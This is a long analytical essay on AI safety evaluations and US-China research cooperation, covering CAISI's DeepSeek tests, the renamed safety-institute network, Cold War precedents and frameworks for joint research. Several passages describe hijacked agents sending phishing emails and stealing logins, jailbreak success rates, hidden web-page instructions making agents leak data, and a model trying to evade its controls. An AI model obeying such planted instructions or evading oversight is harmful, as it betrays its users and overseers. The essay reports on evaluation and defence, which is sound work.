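CAISI, the American centre, published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. In 2024 the British and American institutes had tested an Anthropic model with the developer's cooperation. This time CAISI tested a foreign rival's models because the White House had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate advanced Chinese models.

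The centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
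| Ability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance across 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | With a common trick, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
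| Propaganda | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives |
| Use | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |

Hijacking means diverting an AI agent from the user's task. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Jailbreaking means bypassing a model's safeguards. Both are ordinary safety problems, and a researcher in Beijing could use the results to improve a model as readily as one in Boston.

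Lutnick presented them differently, calling the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) then attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself, but in NIST's press release the comparison of American and "adversary" AI is Lutnick's.

Software developer Eric Hartford was harsher, calling the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that it offered no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. He is right that none of the headline findings concerns a backdoor, even though CAISI's tasks include looking for them. But his objection doesn't refute the results on jailbreaking and hijacking, which are serious weaknesses whether or not anyone planted them.

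The 35% saving refers to a single model, GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's models have downloadable weights, but only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, does. So the headline ratios don't show how much of the security gap is between Chinese and American models and how much is between open and closed ones.

Later evaluations of Chinese models were more mixed. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test only in English would have missed most of the problem. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reports that the model, released in June 2026, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other open Chinese models.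 The assessment adds that anyone who runs an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who publicly championed China's association, accepts part of this point, arguing that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. American testers and Chinese scientists could investigate that claim on the same downloaded models without joining the same institution.

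### Joint tests and the 2026 guidance

As part of the network's own testing programme, members held a joint exercise in July 2025 on evaluating AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because results depend on the software and tools around the model as well as the model itself. Two institutes that give the same model different tools or amounts of time may report different abilities, even if neither has made a mistake.

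In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego alongside the NeurIPS conference and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator of the network, which the United States had first chaired. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentions "safety" only in the old name. It attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and presents the work as a way to build public trust and speed up adoption. The trade publication MLex put the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

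Two months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what members agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before designing a test, explain their methods so that others can repeat it, and read through records of the model's behaviour for errors. They should also choose between measuring the best a model can do and measuring how it performs in ordinary use, because better prompts and tools can reveal abilities that a casual test misses. Members agreed to report statistical uncertainty and to consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently.

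The DeepSeek evaluation meets these standards only in part. Researchers elsewhere can download the Chinese models and repeat the public tests, but not those CAISI kept private. NIST reported that when the centre tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it used the company's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to rule out errors. The centre also ran its agent tests with Inspect, a free tool made by the British institute. Shared software lets institutes compare results without meeting in person, and laboratories outside the network can use it too.

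The first full guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul alongside the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's abilities, keeping comparisons fair and tracking down faults. The document builds on earlier NIST guidance, so the American centre's work remains part of the common method even though the centre has a mandate to seek dominance.

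Three institutes also published papers on questions the members had left open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible while withholding dangerous biological or cybersecurity material and details of successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test would inform, and to begin with cheap tests that show whether a fuller one is worthwhile. The French advice may be the most useful to small institutes that cannot copy a British programme with 100 staff and are in countries with no leading AI company.

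### Whether neutral wording widened the work

Technical wording probably helped to keep the United States in the network. By December 2025, six months had passed since the American centre dropped "safety" from its name, and its officials could more easily defend a measurement project at home than one that sounded like the previous administration's policy. If the Americans had left, the network would have lost much of its expertise and one of its best ways to get access to unreleased models.

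The change of name made the network's purpose less clear. Members did not agree on whether an evaluation should start from a *risk model*, an account of how the ability under test could lead to harm in the real world. Leaving this question open would have been odd under the old name, but a member can now measure how well a model writes software without saying whether that ability is dangerous. This makes agreement easier, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know what harm it could do as well as how it scored.

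The wording did widen the network's potential readership. The guidance is public, and a testing firm in Brazil can follow it without supporting any country's strategy. Chinese laboratories that already test models could also adopt it, which would make their results easier to compare with Western ones. This would allow some coordination without admitting China to the network.

The new name has had no visible effect on membership. After San Diego, the network planned its next meeting at the India AI Impact Summit. India was an obvious candidate to join because it already had an institute and was hosting the summit. The network still had the same ten members when they met in Seoul later that year, though India may not have asked to join.

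## Choosing research that rivals can do together, 2025

The network of safety institutes had no Chinese member, so it never had to decide which research a Western laboratory could safely share with a Chinese one. In 2025 several groups of researchers, mostly in the United States and Britain, took up that question. They drew on the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists cooperated on nuclear safety even though their governments aimed nuclear weapons at each other.

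### Three Cold War precedents

The simplest arrangement dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for nuclear locks, known as Permissive Action Links, without revealing its weapons secrets. This required no joint laboratory or host country. Bucknall and colleagues classify it as unilateral sharing, in which the country that is ahead gives something away because that makes it safer too.

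RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact between the two sides helped. The lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American officials refused Pakistan partly because they feared that, with better control over its weapons, it would keep them at higher readiness. The locks could then have increased the overall danger even while making each weapon safer.

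The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went much further, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's weapons scientists onto their nuclear test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but they had not ratified it because they disagreed about how to check compliance. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that remote measurements could not settle whether a Soviet test had exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried near the bomb to measure how fast the shock wave spreads. The Soviet Union preferred to calculate the size from seismic waves.

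Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides agreed to settle the matter by experiment. Each would set off one explosion at its own site while both teams measured it. The United States hosted the first in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union hosted the second at Semipalatinsk in Central Asia the following month. President Reagan said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the scientists would also discuss the results of both tests.

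The Nevada explosion cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the measuring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. American participants were surprised at how well the teams cooperated. The Soviets even invited them to bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk so they could bore a hole to their exact specifications.

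Each team needed to measure the size of the explosion without learning how the other side built its bombs. The National Archives' list of the experiment's records includes a diagram of an "anti-intrusiveness device" and a document on anti-intrusiveness measures. The list doesn't describe the device, but the name suggests that it kept the instruments from recording more than the two sides had agreed to.

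Comparing methods allowed the governments to agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, as saying that the experiment's main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". But relations had already improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, and both governments wanted the treaty. The experiment is good evidence that joint research can remove a technical obstacle to an agreement, but much weaker evidence that it can make hostile governments want one.

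A standing institution took longer to arrange. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a research centre for scientists of both blocs in 1966, and the Soviet premier, Alexey Kosygin, supported the idea. In 1972, organisations from 12 countries signed the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). IIASA's *Science Diplomacy* lists the countries as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and the two German states. Austria, a neutral country, offered the institute a former Habsburg summer palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna.

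IIASA's members were formally non-governmental, although their governments gave them money and political support. According to IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, the institute had the first permanent computer links for research between East and West, and its scientists pooled their expertise on problems that crossed borders. Neither bloc had to reveal military secrets to work on these problems. The White House withdrew its support in 1982 and restored it in 1990. The institute survived, which suggests that a neutral host and a broad membership can keep a joint project going when one of the main powers loses interest.

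In all three cases, the partners could specify fairly precisely what they would not share. This is harder in AI safety, where a single method may make a model both safer and more useful.

### Four risks

In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues published a method for deciding which AI safety projects rival countries can work on together. Existing research-security guidance gave academics little help with issues specific to a particular technology. The researchers assess a joint project by four risks.

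A project may advance the global frontier by improving what the best AI systems anywhere can do. It may also help the rival more than the country that is ahead. These are separate risks because a technique that improves both countries' models equally leaves the gap unchanged, though a government that wanted the gain for itself would still object. A rival can catch up by using the project's results or the knowledge and computing power that its partner brings.

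Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in China in 1998, shows how ordinary AI research can advance the whole field and also strengthen a rival. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese company 01.AI.

A project may also expose sensitive information about technology other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak. Finally, a project may give a partner the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing a shared computer.

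Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas of research in which cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes sensitive information | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
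| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification suits joint research between rivals because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made. For example, checking a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset reveals much less than an evaluation to find out what data it used. The partners can also agree in advance to verify only properties they both know about. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited its surveillance flights to certified sensors of a set resolution.

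Some of this research carries risks. Mathematical methods for proving that a system meets a specification may uncover properties its developers had not noticed. Inspectors in a data centre may see its security systems. A dishonest partner could also build a hidden way to fake compliance into the tools used to check it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

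Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a company's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They score best because writing them mostly means organising existing knowledge, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. Their main weakness is that a government could use a safety standard to favour its own products, as governments and companies have often done with other international standards. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese misuse of the process is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

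Infrastructure includes shared computing clusters and software for running safety tests. Almost any AI researcher can use these, so they may also help with work unrelated to safety. However, a rival would gain little from one more software package, because many already exist. Sharing a cluster also makes it easier to notice what a partner is doing with it. The bigger worries are that partners may have to reveal details of their existing national systems, and that someone may misuse the cluster or tamper with it.

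Countries could share the cost of a joint computing cluster, as they do for the International Space Station. But ITER, an expensive fusion project that rival powers also fund together, is nine years behind schedule. A similar delay would ruin a joint cluster, because AI hardware becomes outdated so quickly.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, but they can also help improve it, because a good test tries to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators found, for instance, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Developers can use such techniques too, and a numerical test of a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a target. Tests on weapons or cyberattacks also require specialist knowledge that governments guard closely.

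None of the 16 ratings is higher than "moderate", but they describe whole areas, and a badly chosen project could be far riskier than its area as a whole. For instance, standards for protecting model weights count as protocols, yet Bucknall and colleagues warn that careless joint work on them could reveal weaknesses in existing security systems.

They acknowledge other limits. They do not claim that their lists of risks and research areas are complete, and they do not compare the benefits of each area. Nor do they want governments to avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations altogether. The test also has no rule for combining the risks, so one severe risk could outweigh three negligible ones. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution. Chinese officials might rate data-centre inspections as much more dangerous than an author in Oxford would, particularly while the US government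 is trying to find out how many restricted chips China has.

### Three projects put to the test

#### Confirming the computing power behind a model

Suppose two governments agree to tell each other about any training run above a certain size. The total computing power used is:

operations = number of chips × maximum operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds of training

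If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below the 10²⁶ at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report. With 30,000 chips, the total would be just above it. An inspector could establish the total without learning anything about the model's design or training data, so the project would do little to advance AI or help the rival catch up.

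The deciding risk is exposing sensitive information. Designing a device that measures computing power inside a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a visitor who counts the chips will see what type they are and how the owner guards them. The fraction of their maximum speed that the chips achieve may be a trade secret, because it shows how efficient the developer's engineers are.

Some researchers have proposed a measuring device that works independently of the chip's design, which is the most useful safeguard. The two sides would also have to agree on the exact figures it reports, as the nuclear scientists did in 1988. Under these two conditions, joint research on the device looks acceptable, and publishing its software would make a backdoor harder to hide.

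Cheating would still be possible. The device would have to withstand physical tampering. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup, and these might also help find undeclared data centres.

#### Agreeing what counts as an AI incident

Existing databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. A common definition of an incident would let countries collect their own reports and still compare them. The partners would have to decide whether to include, for example, a chatbot's false medical advice, an agent that deletes a company's files, or a model that tries and fails to evade its controls in a laboratory.

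Writing such a definition involves no models, chips or secret data, so it easily passes the test. Sharing information becomes a risk only if the partners later exchange incident reports, because an account of how an AI system broke into a network may describe a weakness that the owner has not yet fixed. The partners can avoid this risk by agreeing on categories without exchanging reports, or by sharing only each incident's type and severity.

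Politics is the harder problem because China's AI safety framework defines risk so broadly that a loose definition of an incident could make political criticism reportable. Limiting the definition to outcomes that both governments want to prevent, such as injuries, interrupted services and unauthorised access to computers, would remove most of this danger. It would leave out discrimination and other harms on which the two sides may not agree.

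#### Testing models for biological-weapons knowledge

Here the partners would want to know whether a model makes it easier to produce a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators can ask the model expert questions or run an *uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Both methods require specialists who know which steps are difficult, and governments want to keep that knowledge from spreading more than any other.

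Rivals cannot run a fully joint test because it would expose sensitive information. A list of good questions would show a rival which obstacles matter most, and discussing the model's answers could be worse. The partners would also need access to each other's models, so they could copy or damage something, and they might learn new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Secure computing environments change part of this verdict. Early trials suggest that evaluators can use them to run a test while keeping their questions private. If only a score came out, one country could test another's model without either side reading the dangerous material. A simpler solution is for countries to develop the statistics and study design together on a harmless task, such as a routine laboratory procedure, and then each test their own models for weapons knowledge. They would then collaborate only on the methods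 and coordinate most of the sensitive work.

Rivals have little prospect of sharing more than this when even the British institute kept its biology findings from the 2024 joint test unpublished.

### RAND's more cautious list

RAND's commentary appeared in January 2025, three months before the four-risk test. It recommends that the United States keep talking to Chinese experts about AI safety but probably avoid technical cooperation. It recommends focusing these talks on risk-management procedures, incident reporting, red lines for dangerous behaviour, and practical lessons about running a safety institute.

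On some of these topics the United States might learn more than it gave away. RAND considers American technical safety research clearly ahead of China's, but all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting. American officials were still discussing how an incident reporting system should work, so Chinese experience could have helped them avoid some mistakes.

RAND also wants contact to begin before it is needed. The lesson it takes from the nuclear locks is that the two governments could respond better to an automated weapon failing during a crisis if their experts already knew and somewhat trusted one another. Meetings that merely repeat points of agreement may therefore be worthwhile, even if they look unproductive at the time.

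The two analyses agree on protocols and disagree mainly about verification. RAND does not discuss verification separately, but its rule against technical cooperation would exclude verification research, which is technical. Bucknall and colleagues rate it among the safest areas. Their approach seems better here, because a project's technical content is a poor guide to whether the partner gains from it. The 1988 experiment was highly technical but revealed little beyond the size of two explosions. However, RAND's rule is easy to apply, and an official who cannot judge a chip design may reasonably prefer it.

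Other proposals drew the boundary more loosely. In a November 2025 article for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Daniel Castro argued that the two countries could cooperate on technical safety without having the same laws. The American think tank ITIF summarised his suggestions as joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing. Red-team projects differ greatly in how much they reveal. Attacking a freely downloadable chatbot to make it insult people reveals almost nothing sensitive, but attacking an unreleased model to see whether it can break into a bank may show a rival both the model's abilities and the method of attack.

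The Singapore Consensus groups safety research by purpose, such as assessing risks or keeping control of systems in use. This helps researchers decide what needs study, but one heading, such as risk assessment, can include both a harmless reliability test and a search for weapons knowledge. Researchers would need something like the four-risk test to choose between them.

### Common ground in official documents

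A topic can be safe to share and still attract no partners if only one side cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that mattered to both countries. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, government plans, company policy papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

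Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or policy each covered. Two authors then separately judged how closely the two countries agreed on each subject and discussed their disagreements. They did not calculate how often different coders agreed, so it is hard to know how much the ratings depend on who made them.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of managing them |
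|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

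The strong agreement is unsurprising, since hardly any government would speak in favour of unreliable AI. The cases of moderate agreement are more informative because they show where the two countries use the same words for different research. Companies in both countries test for bias, for example, but the Chinese developer Baichuan acknowledged that its models might not account for biases that matter outside China. A joint study would be useful here because each side could supply tests that the other lacks.

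Dangerous capabilities are another such case. The question in Biden's order was how much AI would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon compared with what they could already find online. The Chinese state think tank CAICT included hazardous chemicals in its tests, but at first as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese tester might therefore pass a model that refuses to discuss a poison, while an American tester would ask whether the model made an attack easier. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

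Siddiqui and colleagues recommend different settings for different subjects. Governments should discuss weapons-related tests and how to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups. Standards bodies could work on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing for commercial products, without addressing national security. An industry coalition that develops labels for AI-generated media could admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. Unofficial dialogues could cover newer ideas, including the use of AI to test other AI systems.

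Labelling AI-generated media is probably the most promising of these. Documents from both countries support it, and it falls under verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as relatively safe. Both sides are also interested in protecting model weights, but working together on this would be awkward because each may suspect the other of being the most likely thief. They would have to stick to general standards that also keep out criminals.

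Federal executive documents supplied 161 of the study's 189 American passages, but one of the main sources, Biden's order, was no longer policy by the time the study came out. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that American interest in technical standards and in some talks with China has survived changes of president. Even so, a researcher planning a project in 2026 would do better to treat the overlaps as possible subjects and check them against newer documents.

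Siddiqui was also a lead author of the four-risk test, so it is unsurprising that the two fit together well. Their agreement should count for less than agreement between unconnected groups.

### When safety research also improves capability

All these lists assume that people can separate research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more powerful. RAND gives three reasons to doubt this. First, some methods serve both purposes directly. Human feedback, for example, can train a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology. Second, people can repurpose a safety tool, such as by using a test of hacking skill to teach a model to hack. Third, a safety discovery may inspire other advances, as when research into how models work internally led to more efficient designs. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced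 chips.

The objection has a further step, which RAND compares to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes. Someone with better brakes may drive faster. A more reliable model is easier to use in weapons, power stations and other places where failure is dangerous, so making a rival's AI safer might lead the rival to use it more. The expected number of accidents is roughly:

expected accidents = number of uses × chance of an accident per use

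If a shared technique halves the chance of an accident but leads the rival to use AI three times as often, expected accidents rise by 50%. If the rival's use stays the same, expected accidents fall by half. American officials feared the first outcome when they decided not to share nuclear locks with Pakistan. The same concern applies to China only if unreliability is holding back Chinese deployment. That may vary by use, since an army may wait for a dependable system while a company selling cheap chatbots may not.

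One reply is that China's researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND partly accepts this but answers that a delay of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That answer is fair for a method that makes models much better, but less persuasive for a safety technique that adds little to performance, because the rival's less safe systems would stay in use during those months and some of their failures could spread abroad.

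Bucknall and colleagues offer a more practical reply. They accept that safety and capability overlap, and even say that some research may be too dangerous for a country to do alone. But the amount of overlap varies by area. A common definition of an incident or a meter that counts training operations doesn't give anyone a better model. The objection is therefore stronger against sharing new training methods than against cooperation as a whole. The seatbelt problem is harder to avoid, since a well-written protocol might also give a government the confidence to use AI more widely. RAND admits that its own preferred topics carry this risk.

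Experience since 2025 partly fits the ratings. Members of the safety-institute network have shared testing software and general methods more readily than details of dangerous tests. Most members are allies, however, so this is weak evidence of how well the framework would guide rivals. Singapore's work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming is more relevant, though Singapore is not competing with China to build the most powerful models.

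A stricter check would be to give specialists in the United States and China the same descriptions of proposed projects and have them score the four risks separately. Projects that both groups rated as safe would be natural first choices. Where the scores differed, each side would learn from the reasons what the other feared losing and whether a safeguard could protect it.

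## How safety research grew outside the United States and Britain, 2023–2026

Rival countries can share a safety project only if both have researchers to work on it. In early 2023 there were good reasons to doubt that China would have many. Paid positions were rare. Much of the Western discussion came out of effective altruism, a movement that asks how people can do the most good, and the movement's language struck many Chinese listeners as naive. Few people knew both the Western funders and the Chinese laboratories well enough to introduce them.

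China has since developed a substantial research field, mostly in universities and state-backed laboratories that did not need Western donors. There is much less evidence about India, Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and it is less encouraging.

The size of China's safety research field also matters to American policy. "Nathan Goes to China", an episode of the American podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, includes the complaint that about half of American arguments over AI policy end when someone says China doesn't care about safety.

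### Counting Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, keeps a database of Chinese research. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. A paper qualifies only if it studies frontier AI, which mainly means large general-purpose models or models for scientific research. Concordia leaves out military AI and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting model weights from theft.

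By this rule, Chinese researchers produced an average of 6 papers a month for seven months, then nearly 15 a month for the next six. The increase, from roughly 40 papers to almost 90, is too large to be chance, but the field is still small for a country of China's size.

Some of the increase may come from the database's selection rule. A group that had spent years making small image classifiers harder to fool would enter the database only when it tried to do the same for a large language model. Chinese developers were releasing many large language models in 2023, so the count could have risen without any new groups taking up safety research.

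In the 2026 edition of its report, published that July, Concordia found that monthly output of Chinese safety papers rose by roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026, according to *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a syndicated opinion column in The Korea Times. The White House published its AI Action Plan, with its language about winning a race, near the start of that period. American talk of a race therefore did not stop Chinese researchers from working on safety, but it may have made them less likely to work with Americans. The total number of Chinese papers can rise even while the number with foreign co-authors falls.

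### Who does the work

To find the main research groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually supervise the work. A group qualified if one of these people had at least three frontier safety papers in the database. Eleven groups passed. The previous list had 13, but Concordia had set a lower bar for it. These are some of the groups and the work they did:

| Group | Example of its research |
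|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A set of tests with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological harm, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Fudan University, language group | Watermarks for AI-generated text; risks when a model uses software tools |
| Peking University, alignment group | Correcting a strong model with the help of a weaker one |
| Peking University, computer vision group | Reading a model's representation of people's beliefs from its internal activity |
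| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI security group | Dangers of AI agents in scientific laboratories, with an international team |
| Microsoft Research Asia | Preventing the misuse of scientific models in chemistry |
| ByteDance, responsible AI team | *Unlearning*, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model |

Most of the 11 groups are in universities in Beijing or Shanghai. Eight have a senior safety researcher who has won or been nominated for a best-paper prize at a leading conference, or who ranks in the top 2% of the field by citations. Concordia admits that these measures of quality are incomplete and out of date, but they suggest that established scientists took up the subject, which is probably how the field grew without many new jobs.

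Some of the research on the list is hard to assign to one country. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but its safety researchers were in the United States. Microsoft Research Asia is owned by an American company but works in China. A study that classifies papers by where the researchers work would count ByteDance's papers as American and Microsoft Research Asia's as Chinese, while one that classifies them by who owns the laboratory would do the opposite.

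### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese companies are still not open about their own tests, despite progress in the universities. Concordia found in 2026 that only five of ten leading developers had published safety results alongside any release in the previous year.

The research firm SemiAnalysis produced a much lower figure by counting releases instead of companies. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released from 2021 to mid-September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), only nine of which had results available by launch. The firm did not count general assurances that a model had been through safety training.

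Both figures can be right. Concordia would count a company with 100 releases and one published test as disclosing, while SemiAnalysis would give it a rate of 1%. Many of the 857 releases may also have been minor versions. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable number for American developers, so its figure cannot show how far behind the Chinese companies are. The figure also does not cover tests that companies ran but did not publish.

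One of its findings is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control together. This is more worrying because frontier models are the most capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

Outsiders can fill part of this gap, because they can test models without the developer's help. Concordia runs a monitoring platform for this purpose. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold. Foreign researchers may learn more about the safety of Chinese models from such work than from the companies.

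### What drove the growth

#### Domestic policy

Chinese regulation creates steady demand for some kinds of safety work. Companies must get onto a government list before launching an AI product publicly, and the list had more than 6,000 approved companies by March 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Vendors sell help with the application, and specialist firms offer wider safety services. CAICT, the state think tank that tests models, also invites companies to register for its assessments, then publicises the results and issues certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

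Much of this work has little to do with the papers in Concordia's database. In 2024 the safety committees of Chinese industry associations focused mainly on the content models produce and on data security. Official interest in frontier risks came later. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. The following month TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up a working group on these risks and chose Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, to lead it.

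These two steps followed the first jump in papers by about two years, so they cannot have caused it. They may have contributed to later growth, although practice has lagged behind the announcements. The first results CAICT released in 2026 concerned AI agents on personal devices, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, spread quickly in China in early 2026, and the response to it is a better example of domestic concern producing research. In February a government vulnerability database carried a warning of high security risks in some versions. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make an agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the title passed a million views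 on the social network RedNote.

Researchers were working on the same problem. Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a framework for securing such agents at each stage of their use, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for checking them. Researchers at CAICT and two universities found a weakness and wrote a fix. The newsletter does not show that the official warnings prompted this work, since the researchers may have seen the danger themselves. Either way, they had a domestic reason to act and did not need to be persuaded at a foreign conference.

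#### Foreign contact

Foreign research influenced what Chinese groups studied. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese partner tried to improve on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. A Tsinghua group and the company RealAI tested whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, in turn included ByteDance's paper on unlearning in its list of the best safety papers of 2023.

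Researchers on the two sides could do all of this without meeting, by reading papers and using a public chatbot. This may be why the field could grow while relations between the governments were poor.

Some contact led to joint standards. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation, published two standards for testing the security of generative AI. Their writers and reviewers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and NIST, as well as Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group. Ant Group employees wrote most of the standard on large language models. This supports the view that rivals find it easier to work together on agreed procedures than on models or computing clusters.

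Concordia has become one of the links that seemed to be missing in 2023. One of its research managers, Duan Yawen, co-wrote an international index of the safety features of AI agents. Concordia also organised a workshop on downloadable models at a conference in Paris with the researchers Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani. In early 2026 it was about to take on seven more people. But one organisation cannot make introductions for a whole research community, and if the Chinese authorities stopped tolerating Concordia, much of this contact might end.

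#### More AI research of every kind

The simplest explanation for the rise in Chinese safety papers is that Chinese AI research as a whole was growing. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). More students and money for AI would produce more safety papers even if safety's share of research stayed the same. Dividing Concordia's monthly count of safety papers by the number of Chinese papers on large models would test this. If the ratio is rising, something is drawing researchers to safety in particular.

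I think the first increase was mostly due to the arrival of large models and to strong university groups. Many of the questions came from foreign work, and government interest probably became more important from 2025.

### Why China has few independent safety groups

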